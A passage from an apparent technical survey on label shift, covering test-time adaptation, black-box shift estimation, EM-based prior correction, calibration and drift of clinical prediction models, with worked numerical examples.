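In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) tested the technique on three image collections whose class proportions differ without resampling. He trained three kinds of network on one collection at a time and recalculated the statistics on another. Average F1 fell by 0.119 for ResNet50 and 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0, but rose by 0.013 for MobileNetV2. The harm tended to be larger when the class proportions differed more (rank correlation 0.62 across 18 results).

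This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The 18 results come from three pairs of collections, each tested in both directions with three networks, so there are only about three different distances between class proportions. The collections also differ in more than class proportions, since one consists of studio images on a white background and the other two consist of images taken in the field.

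*pFedBBN* (2025) proposes calculating separate statistics for each class and averaging them with equal weight, so that common classes don't dominate. With the true classes, this would keep the cut-off in the bell-curve example at 0. The true classes are unknown during use, so the method relies on predicted ones. If the original classifier supplied the predictions in the example, the cut-off would move to about −0.23 and the error would be 21%, which is much better than 38% but still worse than leaving the classifier unchanged.

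### Entropy minimisation

Another form of test-time adaptation trains the network to be more confident. The entropy of a prediction is low when one class gets nearly all the probability and high when many classes get similar amounts. A popular method called Tent adjusts the network's normalisation layers after each batch to lower the average entropy. This can help because confident predictions are more often right. But a network can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty. Training sometimes ends in this state, which is called collapse.

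*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Tent on distorted photographs from 1,000 classes, presented one class at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 kinds of distortion.

| Network | Type of normalisation | Without adaptation | With Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Batch | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNet50 | Group | 30.6 | 22.0 |
| ViT | Layer | 29.9 | 47.3 |

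Sorting does not affect the overall accuracy of an unchanged network, so the adaptation caused the entire fall from 18.0% to 2.1%. With batch normalisation, Tent also recalculates the mean and standard deviation from each batch, and here each batch contained images from very few classes. Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem because they calculate their statistics from each image separately.

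These alternatives do not always prevent collapse. Tent improved the ViT network's accuracy on 12 of the 15 distortions, but on snow it reduced accuracy from 15.8% to 7.7%. Collapse can also occur without skewed classes, as it did when the network with group normalisation was given shuffled images with severe noise.

Niu and colleagues found that the features became biased towards a few classes before the network collapsed, and that some noisy images caused unusually large updates. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to groups of features that merge when the inputs change. The network then predicts one class too often, and minimising entropy strengthens this bias. The paper's remedy, which balances the contributions of the predicted classes during adaptation, stabilised the method in tests on medical and ordinary images. However, the paper acknowledges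 that the remedy's estimate may get worse under imbalanced target shift.

Niu and colleagues store an average feature vector for each class and discourage the network from favouring any class when it classifies the average of those vectors. Each class counts equally in that average, however many images it has. This and other safeguards raised accuracy on the sorted photographs to 51.7% for the network with group normalisation and 64.6% for ViT. But all 1,000 classes were equally common over the whole test, so the result doesn't show how well the remedy would work if some classes stayed rare.

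### Adjusting only the outputs

It is safer to leave the network unchanged and correct its output probabilities. The distribution of scores within each class then stays the same under target shift, and a skewed stream of inputs helps predict which classes to expect.

In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapt CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Their method estimates the class proportions from the images seen so far and uses them to reweight CLIP's outputs. When it has seen only a few images, it relies mostly on proportions chosen in advance. It improved on earlier methods across 14 datasets. One weak point is the assumption that all classes were equally common in CLIP's training data, since the true proportions are unknown.

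The order of the inputs can help too. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each class follows each other class. If a motion sensor's signal could mean either walking or running, and the wearer was sitting a moment ago, walking is more likely. The method applies Bayes' rule with these estimates in place of fixed class proportions, and keeps the original prediction when the order is uninformative. On images from wildlife cameras, sensor recordings and text, it raised average accuracy by 1.5 points over the unadapted networks. Tent gained only 0.45 points on the same data, even though Kim and colleagues reset it every 100 examples to limit the build-up of errors.

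## How much of the loss can be repaired without new labels

Correcting for new class proportions can remove a classifier's regret, which is its error above the lowest attainable, but cannot lower that minimum. For the classifier trained on equal numbers from the bell curves at −1 and +1, a correction at 5% positive would remove nearly 12 of the 15.9 percentage points of error. The remaining 4 or so points come from the overlap between the curves. A correction also cannot repair the mistakes of a network trained on too few examples of some classes.

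Correcting the odds requires only the new class proportions, which a developer without new labels has to estimate. A rough estimate is often good enough, because a small error in the proportions, like a small shift, causes little regret. If 5% of examples are positive but the developer estimates 10%, the corrected bell-curve classifier has an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 4.0% for the exact correction.

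### Counting answers and correcting the count

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new proportions with a method they call black-box shift estimation, which needs only the classifier's answers. Suppose that on labelled source data a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and flags 10% of negatives. It then answers "positive" for 18% of the unlabelled target examples. Under target shift both rates still hold, so the share of positives in the target, π, must satisfy

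0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18

The solution is π = 10%. Half of the classifier's positive predictions are false alarms, so the 18% it labels positive is nearly twice the true share of positives.

The pneumonia clinic's classifier flags 62% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of healthy patients. In January it flagged 5% of all patients. By the same calculation, the estimated rate of pneumonia is 8%, provided that only the class proportions have changed.

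With more classes there is one equation for each possible answer i:

share of target examples with answer i = the sum of p(ŷ = i, y) × w(y) over all classes y

The numbers p(ŷ = i, y) form the confusion matrix, expressed as shares of the source data, and the unknowns w(y) are the importance weights. If the source in the first example was half positive, the equations are

0.45 w(positive) + 0.05 w(negative) = 0.18

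0.05 w(positive) + 0.45 w(negative) = 0.82

They give weights of 0.2 and 1.8, which turn the source proportions of 50:50 into 10:90.

The developer must measure the confusion matrix on source examples that the classifier did not train on. If measurements on the training data gave a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%, the estimated share of positives would be 16.7% instead of 10%. Lipton and colleagues therefore train the classifier on one half of the source data and measure the confusion matrix on the other half.

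Sampling noise can also make an estimate negative. If the classifier in the example flagged only 8% of the target, the estimate would be −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

Besides target shift, the method requires that every class in the target occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. Invertibility means that no class's distribution of predictions is a mixture of the other classes' distributions. The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated, and even a two-class classifier that is always wrong would work.

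The second condition fails if a classifier produces the same mix of predictions for bacterial and viral pneumonia. The total number of pneumonia cases is still recoverable, and Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting its predictions can also help when a rare class never gets the highest score but gets a higher score for its own members than for others.

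### How precise the estimate is

With 1,000 target examples, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Labelling the same examples would reduce it to 0.9 points. A classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% would give a standard error of 7.8 points, because dividing by the difference between the two rates, now only 0.2, magnifies the noise in the count.

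The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, plays the part of this difference when there are many classes. It measures how little the answers change under the change in class weights that is hardest to see. With balanced source data it is 0.4 for the 90% classifier, 0.1 for the 60% classifier and zero for a coin toss. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

squared error of the weights ≤ (C/σ²) × [‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m]

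Here n is the number of source examples used for the confusion matrix, m the number of target examples, k the number of classes, ‖w‖² the sum of the squared true weights and C a constant. The paper calls σ the smallest eigenvalue, but the relevant quantity for a nonsymmetric matrix is the smallest singular value. Collecting more target data shrinks only the second term. The first term is larger when a class that was rare in the source has become common, because its weight is then large.

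The theorem shows how the error depends on these quantities, but it is far too conservative to serve as an error bar. It applies only if n exceeds 80 log n / σ². At the clinic, where σ is about 0.0006, this would require more than four billion source patients. In practice, the main uncertainty is the clinic's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is between 52% and 72%, the January rate is between 6.9% and 9.5%. Both ends of that range are much closer to the truth than the old 0.1%.

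### Testing whether a shift has occurred

Under the same conditions, the class proportions change if and only if the distribution of the classifier's answers changes. A developer can therefore test for target shift by comparing the answers on source and target data with a standard two-sample test.

Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from the source data. With no shift, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half of the fives, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels. Better-trained classifiers made the test more sensitive. The classifier's answers are easier to compare than the images because each answer is a single number, while an image has hundreds.

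The test can miss a change in a rare class. If pneumonia at the clinic doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of flags per 1,000 patients would rise from 1.0 to 1.6, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. A positive result is also ambiguous, because a new scanner can change the classifier's answers even if class proportions stay the same.

When shifts are only occasional, correcting the classifier while there is no shift adds noise for no benefit. Lipton and colleagues propose correcting it only when a test indicates a shift.

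### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens and colleagues' 2002 method uses the classifier's probabilities and needs no confusion matrix. It repeats two steps:

1. Correct the probabilities of every target example, using the current guess of the class proportions.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target examples, and use the averages as the new guess.

The first guess at the target proportions is the source proportions. Suppose the earlier classifier, trained on balanced data, outputs a probability of 0.9 for the examples it calls positive and 0.1 for the others. On the target, 18% of examples get 0.9. The average probability across all target examples is 24%, which becomes the second guess for the share of positives. With that share, the two probabilities become 0.74 and 0.03, which average 16% across the target. The next guesses are 13%, 12% and 11%, and they settle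 at 10%, the same answer as before.

The procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models with hidden variables, which here are the labels. It finds the class proportions that make the observed target inputs most likely. Alexandari and colleagues prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this likelihood is a concave function of the proportions, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

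EM relies on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. If the classifier were overconfident and output 0.99 and 0.01 for the same examples, EM would settle at 17% instead of 10%, and if it were underconfident and output 0.85 and 0.15, at 4%. In this example, the error is proportional to the size of the shift and disappears if the target is still half positive, so a developer who tried the method on unshifted data would not notice the problem.

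### Calibration with a constant for each class

Temperature scaling uses a single divisor, so it cannot correct a network's tendency to favour certain classes. Alexandari and colleagues' bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, and fits the constants and the divisor together on held-out source data.

They also found that EM's result depends heavily on the source proportions in its formula, which can come from the source labels or from the network's average probabilities on source data. Suppose 10% of source examples belong to a class, but the network gives that class an average probability of 15%. If the formula uses 10%, EM's first step returns 15% even on unshifted data. The next step then raises the estimate further, as if the class had really become more common. If the formula uses 15%, the estimate stays at 15%.

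On the retina photographs, a poor combination of these choices greatly reduced accuracy. The table gives the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%.

| Recalibration | Source proportions from average probabilities | Source proportions from labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −3.4 |
| Temperature scaling | +2.7 | −65.3 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | +4.6 | +4.6 |

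Fitting the class constants makes the average probabilities match the label proportions, so averaging the probabilities and counting the labels give the same result. Without the constants, the better choice is less clear. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* found that counting labels gave better estimates on digits and small photographs.

### Why the full probabilities give better estimates

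*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explained how the two methods are related. Both look for class proportions that reproduce the distribution of the classifier's outputs on the target data. Black-box shift estimation usually reduces each output to a single predicted class, while EM uses all the class probabilities.

Given enough target data, EM provably finds the true proportions if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix computed from them is invertible. Calibration means that among all source examples given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. If calibration is imperfect, the error bound is the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of target examples, and a calibration term, which more target data does not reduce.

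In their experiments, EM with bias-corrected calibration had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix methods, with the largest advantage under severe shifts. When they gave EM only the coarse probabilities that a confusion matrix provides, like the 0.9 and 0.1 above, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. The advantage therefore came from the detail in the probabilities, not from the way EM fits them.

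With the bell curves at −1 and +1, which Garg and colleagues also used, inputs of 0.1 and 3 both count as "positive", although 3 is much stronger evidence. Using the exact probabilities instead of these labels reduces the squared error of the estimated share by a factor of only 1.2 when half of the examples are positive. At 5% positive, the factor is 2.3, because most positive predictions are then false alarms and the strength of the evidence matters more.

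### Many classes and mild shifts

An estimate of the class proportions is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming that they haven't changed. The table compares the average error of that assumption, calculated for the random Dirichlet shifts used by Alexandari and colleagues, with their median results for the largest samples. The numbers are mean squared errors of the weights, so smaller is better.

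| Method | CIFAR-10, mild shift | CIFAR-10, severe shift | CIFAR-100, mild shift | CIFAR-100, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no shift | 0.089 | 4.5 | 0.099 | 9.0 |
| Confusion matrix from scores | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| The same, regularised | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.0006 | 0.0080 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| EM, with class constants | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.088 | 0.12 |

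With ten classes, every method was far better than assuming no shift, but hardly any were with 100 classes and a mild shift. The samples had 10,000 images, or about 100 per class, and the noise in the estimates was as large as the shift. Under a severe shift, even the worst estimate was much better than assuming no shift.

Calibrated EM was not always the best method. For the mild shift on CIFAR-100, the regularised method did better when it also used recalibrated probabilities, reaching 0.073.

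### Trusting the estimate only partly

The regularised method comes from *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues write each weight as one plus a change and penalise large changes when they solve the equations. This prevents a nearly singular confusion matrix from producing very large weights. Unlike the error bound of Lipton and colleagues, theirs does not require a minimum number of examples, and it is the tighter of the two when there are many classes.

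Multiplying each class weight's estimated difference from 1 by a number λ between 0 and 1 makes the correction smaller. For the classifier with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.6 and 1.4. These correspond to 30% positives, halfway between the old share of 50% and the estimated 10%.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested different values of λ, which sets how much of the estimated weights to apply, on handwritten digits. They used 1,000 source examples in which five of the ten digits were rare. With fewer than about 10 target examples, ignoring the estimate gave the most accurate classifier. Partial weights were best between 10 and 500 examples, and full weights were best above 1,000. When the initial classifier was better, full weights became worthwhile with fewer target examples. They acknowledge that in some of their experiments a classifier trained on unweighted data was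 more accurate than every corrected one.

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can increase the error. In the bell-curve example, suppose the classes are still equally common, and the developer estimates the share of positives from the classifier's answers on 100 unlabelled examples. The estimate will usually be between 36% and 64%, and correcting with it adds at most one percentage point to the error of 15.9%. With 20 examples, the estimate could easily be as low as 18%, which would add six points.

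### Robust and incremental estimators

Unlabelled data often contain stray examples that belong to none of the classes, such as an X-ray of a foot in a set of chest X-rays. Lecestre, in a revision from February 2026, proves that the maximum likelihood estimate, which EM computes, tolerates a small share of them. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, then with high probability

(sum of the absolute errors in the proportions)² ≤ constant × [share of stray examples + k log(n/k) / n]

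Here n is the number of target examples. The bound holds whatever the stray examples look like. With 10 classes and 10,000 examples, the second term in the brackets is about 0.007, so stray examples have little effect on the guarantee if they make up well under 0.7% of the examples.

Without stray examples, this rate is close to the best possible. In the worst case, even someone who saw the labels of all n target examples would make a total error of order √(k/n), and Lecestre's bound is larger only by a logarithmic factor and the constant. But the constant grows when the classes are hard to tell apart, and one of the numbers in it is 2.1 million, so the theorem cannot provide error bars for a real dataset.

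Lecestre sees the result as support for Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM was more robust than the confusion-matrix method. But the theorem does not compare the two, and the confusion-matrix method is also fairly robust. If 1% of the target examples were stray and the 90% classifier flagged all of them, the method's estimate would rise only from 10% to 11%.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a method called LEIP, which sorts the target examples by the classifier's confidence and counts the predicted classes in the most confident group. It then goes through the remaining examples in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one's probabilities with the class proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting prediction to the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities of all the examples with the final proportions and counts the predictions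 again.

On CIFAR-10, when the network was calibrated with a constant and a divisor for each class, LEIP had about half the squared error of EM under a mild shift and slightly less than EM under a severe one. When the network was not calibrated, the regularised confusion-matrix method was more accurate than both.

LEIP depends on an accurate classifier, as the paper states, because it counts the classifier's answers without correcting the count. With the bell curves at 5% positive, even a perfectly corrected classifier answers "positive" for only 2.2% of examples, because it misses most of the positives. If LEIP's last step started from the correct proportions, it would report at most about 2.2%, however much data it had. This matters little for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are easy to classify, but it could matter a great deal for a disease that is hard to see.

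The paper's experiments also include the simplest method, which counts the unchanged classifier's answers without correcting the count. Under severe shifts on CIFAR-10, its error was about 50 times that of the best method. Under mild shifts, with only 1,000 labelled source images for calibration and for the confusion matrix, it was more accurate than EM, LEIP and the regularised method. The same happened on handwritten digits with 500 or 1,500 labelled images. With few source labels, correcting the count can add more error than it removes.

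### How much accuracy returns

The gain from a correction depends on whether a class's share grows or shrinks. When Alexandari and colleagues raised the share of one CIFAR-10 class from 10% to 90%, EM with class constants improved accuracy by 17.4 points. When they reduced the share to 1%, the gain was only 1.2 points. The small gain is expected, since the other nine classes keep the same proportions to each other when one class nearly disappears.

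Recalibration accounts for some of these gains. Without it, EM gained 15.9 and 0.8 points in the same two tests. On the retina photographs, recalibration contributed about half of the gain.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports that correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly under severe shifts, while the average sensitivity over all classes fell markedly. Under milder shifts, the correction made no significant difference to accuracy. The paper concludes that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

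The correction can lower average sensitivity even when it works, because it minimises the overall error and so misses more examples of rare classes, as it did with the bell curves. A developer who cares equally about every class should leave a classifier trained on balanced data uncorrected, or weight mistakes on rare classes more heavily.

The method of correction also matters. Lipton and colleagues, like Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, retrain the classifier on weighted source examples. In deep networks, the effect of such weights fades as training continues, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. Correcting the output probabilities avoids this problem and takes almost no computation, but the probabilities must be calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues note that correcting uncalibrated probabilities with weights from a confusion matrix sometimes reduced accuracy.

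### Proportions that keep changing

All these methods assume that the target examples come from a single population. If the proportions keep changing, the simplest solution is to use only examples from a recent window. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window contains more examples but gives a less up-to-date estimate.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day and uses the classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The share of patients who are ill has been rising by 0.2 percentage points a day and is now 10%. The table gives the approximate errors of the estimate in percentage points.

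| Window | Standard error from sampling | Error from old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 days | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 0.9 | 2.9 |

A window of about 10 days is best in this case. If the share were rising by one point a day, the best window would be three or four days. The clinic does not know in advance how fast the share will change, so it has to choose the window partly by guesswork. It can keep using the same confusion matrix as long as the classifier stays the same, but any error in the classifier's measured sensitivity then shifts the estimate from every window in the same direction.

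A short window can also make the estimated share of a rare class zero if no example appears for a few days. The corrected classifier will then never predict that class, however clear the next case is. Choosing λ below 1 prevents this because it keeps every weight above zero.

LEIP has to sort the whole set of target examples before it starts, so it does not handle proportions that keep changing, despite the word "incremental" in the paper's title. The paper leaves data streams to future work.

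In the CIFAR-10 streams of Wu and colleagues, a correction that tracked the class proportions could have reduced the error more than a fixed one. When dogs and cats took turns as the most common class, the best fixed correction reduced the error by only 1.4 points. During the periods when dogs made up 55% of the images, a correction for that mix would have reduced the error by 4.6 points. Those periods were half of the stream, so applying the correction only then would have reduced the overall error by 2.3 points, even with no correction while cats were common.

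## When the classes themselves change too

All the corrections for target shift rely on the classifier's error rate for each class staying the same. Medical teaching often makes the same assumption about diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", though it mentions that study design and the choice of patients can make them vary with prevalence.

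### Sensitivity and specificity at different prevalences

Reviews of diagnostic tests offer a way to check this, because they combine studies of the same test from places where the disease is more or less common. Suitable reviews published between 2003 and 2020 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, cover 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses. On average, tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity where the condition was more common.

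In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected an ill patient were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter. The odds that it gave a healthy patient a negative result were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter would have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest, so its false positive rate would nearly double.

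Results were more mixed in an older collection of 416 studies in 23 meta-analyses. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in eight of the 23. Specificity was lower at high prevalence in all eight, but sensitivity was higher in only two. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. One of the largest changes was for CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. A positive scan multiplied the odds of a clot by about 25 at 25% prevalence and by only 2.4 at 82%.

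The accuracy of some tests hardly changes with prevalence. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay* reports on a laboratory test for a gut infection. Sensitivity was 99% and specificity 96% in studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive, compared with 97% and 95% in the others. Results still varied a good deal between studies, so something other than prevalence must have affected them.

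These figures come from comparisons between different studies, so they don't show that prevalence itself changes a test's accuracy. Doctors who expect to find a disease may also be more likely to call an unclear scan positive, which would produce the same rise in sensitivity and fall in specificity. A classifier with a fixed threshold can't adjust to expectations like this, so its error rates may vary less than those of the tests in these studies.

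### Mild cases, severe cases and wrong labels

The mix of mild and severe cases often changes with how common a disease is. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) simulates a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous measure. When the average falls, fewer people are above the cut-off, and those who are tend to be only just above it. Healthy people tend to be further below it, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. In the simulation, both varied by about 30%.

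An example shows how this affects an estimate of the class proportions. Suppose severity follows a bell curve, and the test measures it with a random error half as large as the spread between people. If half the population is above the cut-off, sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. If the curve moves down until only 10% are above the cut-off, sensitivity is 77% and specificity is 95%.

The test now flags 12.6% of people. At the old false positive rate, it would flag 15% even if nobody were ill. Black-box shift estimation, which corrects the count using the old sensitivity and false positive rate, would therefore estimate the prevalence at −3%, which would be read as nobody being ill when one person in ten is. More generally, if sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise when prevalence rises and fall when it falls, the method exaggerates the shift in either direction.

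Mistakes in the labels can produce the same pattern without any change in the patients. Suppose a test is perfect, but the reference diagnosis misses 10% of ill people and wrongly labels 2% of healthy people as ill. If 2% of people are ill, about half of those labelled "ill" are healthy, and the test's measured sensitivity is only 48%. If half of people are ill, measured sensitivity rises to 98%, but measured specificity falls from 99.8% to 91% because more of the people labelled "healthy" are ill.

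During the COVID-19 pandemic, the class proportions and the classes themselves changed together. The share of positive tests rose and fell. Meanwhile, vaccines and new treatments made severe illness less common, the typical age of patients changed from wave to wave, and new variants caused different symptoms. Loss of smell, for example, was much less common with Omicron than with earlier variants. For a classifier trained on patients' symptoms in 2020, both p(ill) and p(x|ill) would have been different in 2022.

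Accuracy also depended on who took the test. *Response to the letter by Prof Jonathan Deeks* defends a study of a rapid COVID-19 test in general practices, which found a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 89.1%. These figures excluded 1,525 patients whom the doctors had not suspected of having COVID-19. The researchers calculate that if 10% of these patients had belonged in the study, sensitivity would have been 92.4% and specificity 93.3%. This is weak evidence because it rests on the doctors' recollections and on assumptions about people who never had the reference test.

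### A small error when positives are rare

Small changes within a class matter most when the other class is rare. Suppose a developer believes that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, but the false positive rate on the target is really 12%. If 1% of target examples are positive, the classifier flags

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 12% = 12.8%

of them. Correcting this count with the wrong rate gives

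(12.8% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 3.5%

The estimate is three and a half times the true share. If half of the examples were positive, the same mistake would give an estimate of 51.25% instead of 50%, which hardly matters.

The estimate of 3.5% also makes the corrected probabilities wrong. Every example's odds are about 3.6 times what they should be, so an example with a true 10% chance of being positive gets 28%. If 2% of the source was positive, the uncorrected odds were only about twice what they should be, and the developer would have done better to leave the classifier alone.

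If the false positive rate had fallen to 8% instead, the estimate would be −1.5%, which the method would round up to zero.

Collecting more unlabelled data does not correct the estimate. With 1,000 target examples, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a careful developer would at least see that 3.5% is uncertain. With 100,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.13 points, which makes the wrong estimate look very precise.

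An error in the sensitivity does much less harm here. If the sensitivity were really 80% and the false positive rate were 10% as believed, the estimate would be 0.9%. For rare classes, the developer mainly needs to know the false positive rate on the target. Unfortunately, specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, varied more consistently with prevalence than sensitivity did in the medical studies.

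### Weaker assumptions

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow some change within the classes.

Generalized label shift, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced in 2020, relaxes target shift by requiring only that features computed from the input, rather than the input itself, have the same distribution within each class in source and target. If a new scanner prints a different logo in the corner of every X-ray, features that describe only the lungs may qualify even though the whole images don't. The confusion-matrix method then works for any classifier that uses only those features. Finding them is hard because, without target labels, nobody can check whether features match within each class, and a feature with the same value for every input always qualifies but is useless for classification.

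Relaxed label shift, the setting of the RLSbench benchmark, lets each class-conditional distribution move by up to a small distance ε. If ε is a total variation distance, no class error rate can change by more than ε. With two classes and plenty of data, it follows that

error in the estimated share of positives ≤ ε / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the classifier above and an ε of 2 percentage points, the estimate can be off by at most 2.5 points. If the estimate is 50%, the true share is between 47.5% and 52.5%, but if the estimate is 3.5%, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The assumption gives a range instead of a single answer, and the developer still has to guess ε.

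Under conditional probability shift, the input has two parts, such as a patient's age and symptoms. The chance of illness at a given age may change, but the distribution of symptoms must stay the same among ill people of that age and among healthy people of that age. *A generalized approach to label shift*, which introduced the assumption in 2025, gives an example with equal numbers of younger and older people. In the source, 20% of the younger group and 40% of the older group are ill. In the target, the figures are 10% and 50%.

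The overall share is 30% both times, so a method that corrects only for a change in the overall class proportions would change nothing. The right correction multiplies each old posterior by q(y|z)/p(y|z) and rescales. A patient with a 50% chance of illness according to the old classifier really has a 60% chance if older and 31% if younger.

The paper estimates q(y|z) with a version of the EM method that fits a regression model instead of a single set of proportions. On artificial data and on MIMIC, a database of hospital patients, this gave higher balanced accuracy than existing methods, especially when the overall proportions hadn't changed. But the developer has to choose the right z, and the assumption also fails if the mix of mild and severe cases changes within each age group.

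Factorizable joint shift combines target shift and covariate shift:

q(x, y) = p(x, y) × a(x) × b(y)

This is target shift when a(x) is always 1 and covariate shift when b(y) is always 1. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, extends the theory from classes to labels of any kind, including numbers such as blood pressure. He also proves in this general setting that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a target shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round.

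This assumption keeps the correction simple. With two classes, every example's odds change by the same factor, b(ill)/b(healthy), as under pure target shift. But this factor no longer has to match the change in the class proportions, and we cannot work it out from unlabelled data. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* proves that with two classes, once the target inputs are known, exactly one factorizable joint shift fits each possible share of positives. In the coughing town, any share of ill people would fit the unlabelled data.

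To get a single answer, one can require b(y) to equal the importance weights. According to Tasche, this leads to the same equations as the EM method. So if EM converges to positive proportions, some factorizable joint shift with those proportions normally matches the target inputs exactly. EM's convergence is therefore no evidence about whether the shift is target shift. A more informative check is whether the old classes, mixed in the estimated proportions, reproduce the target inputs.

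### Dividing a drop in performance among its causes

With some labeled examples from the target, a developer can measure how much of a rise in error comes from the change in class proportions. The developer weights each class's old error rate by its new proportion, adds the results, and compares the total with the actual error on the target. The numbers below are invented.

| | Share ill | Error among the ill | Error among the healthy | Overall error |
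|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| New proportions, old error rates | 30% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Old proportions, new error rates | 10% | 40% | 8% | 11.2% |
| Target | 30% | 40% | 8% | 17.6% |

The error rose by 10.1 percentage points. If the proportions are changed first, they account for 5.0 points and the error rates for 5.1. If the error rates are changed first, they account for 3.7 points and the proportions for 6.4. The split depends on the order because the extra ill patients add more to the error when the classifier also misses more of them. Neither order is more correct, so one can report both splits or their average.

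Suppose the classifier misses 50% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, in both source and target. If the mild share of cases rises from half to three quarters, the error among the ill rises from 30% to 40%, as in the table. Labels for severity would allow a further split of the ill into mild and severe classes, which would restore target shift among them, as with bacterial and viral pneumonia.

Several changes can occur together, as they did for a set of models that predict kidney injury in hospital. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed models built from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2% by 2012. Patients were also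 older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and they took more of various medicines. The models ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

The fall in kidney injuries explains part of this. If nothing else had changed, the odds from any type of model calibrated in 2003 would have been about 26% too high by the end. But *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's thesis on veterans' hospital admissions, found that the calibration of random forests and neural networks drifted less than that of regression models. This difference suggests that the relation between the predictors and the outcome changed too, since different types of model use the predictors differently. It isn't proof, because the models may not have been equally well calibrated at the start.

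Target shift alone clearly doesn't explain how predictions changed for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. If only the share of patients who died had fallen, the average prediction would have fallen too, because patients who die have higher predicted risks on average than those who survive. The patients' characteristics must have shifted toward higher predicted risk while their real chances improved.

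The remedy depends on whether the error is the same for everyone. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia, distinguishes "level drift" from "structural drift". In level drift, the predictors keep their relative weights and only the baseline risk changes, so adding a constant to the log-odds is enough. A factorizable joint shift requires the same correction. In structural drift, the weights change, so the developer has to refit the model.

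In Silesia, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a patient characteristic and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet the model as a whole showed only level drift, because these changes partly cancelled out. A new baseline may therefore be enough even when the associations between individual predictors and the outcome have changed.

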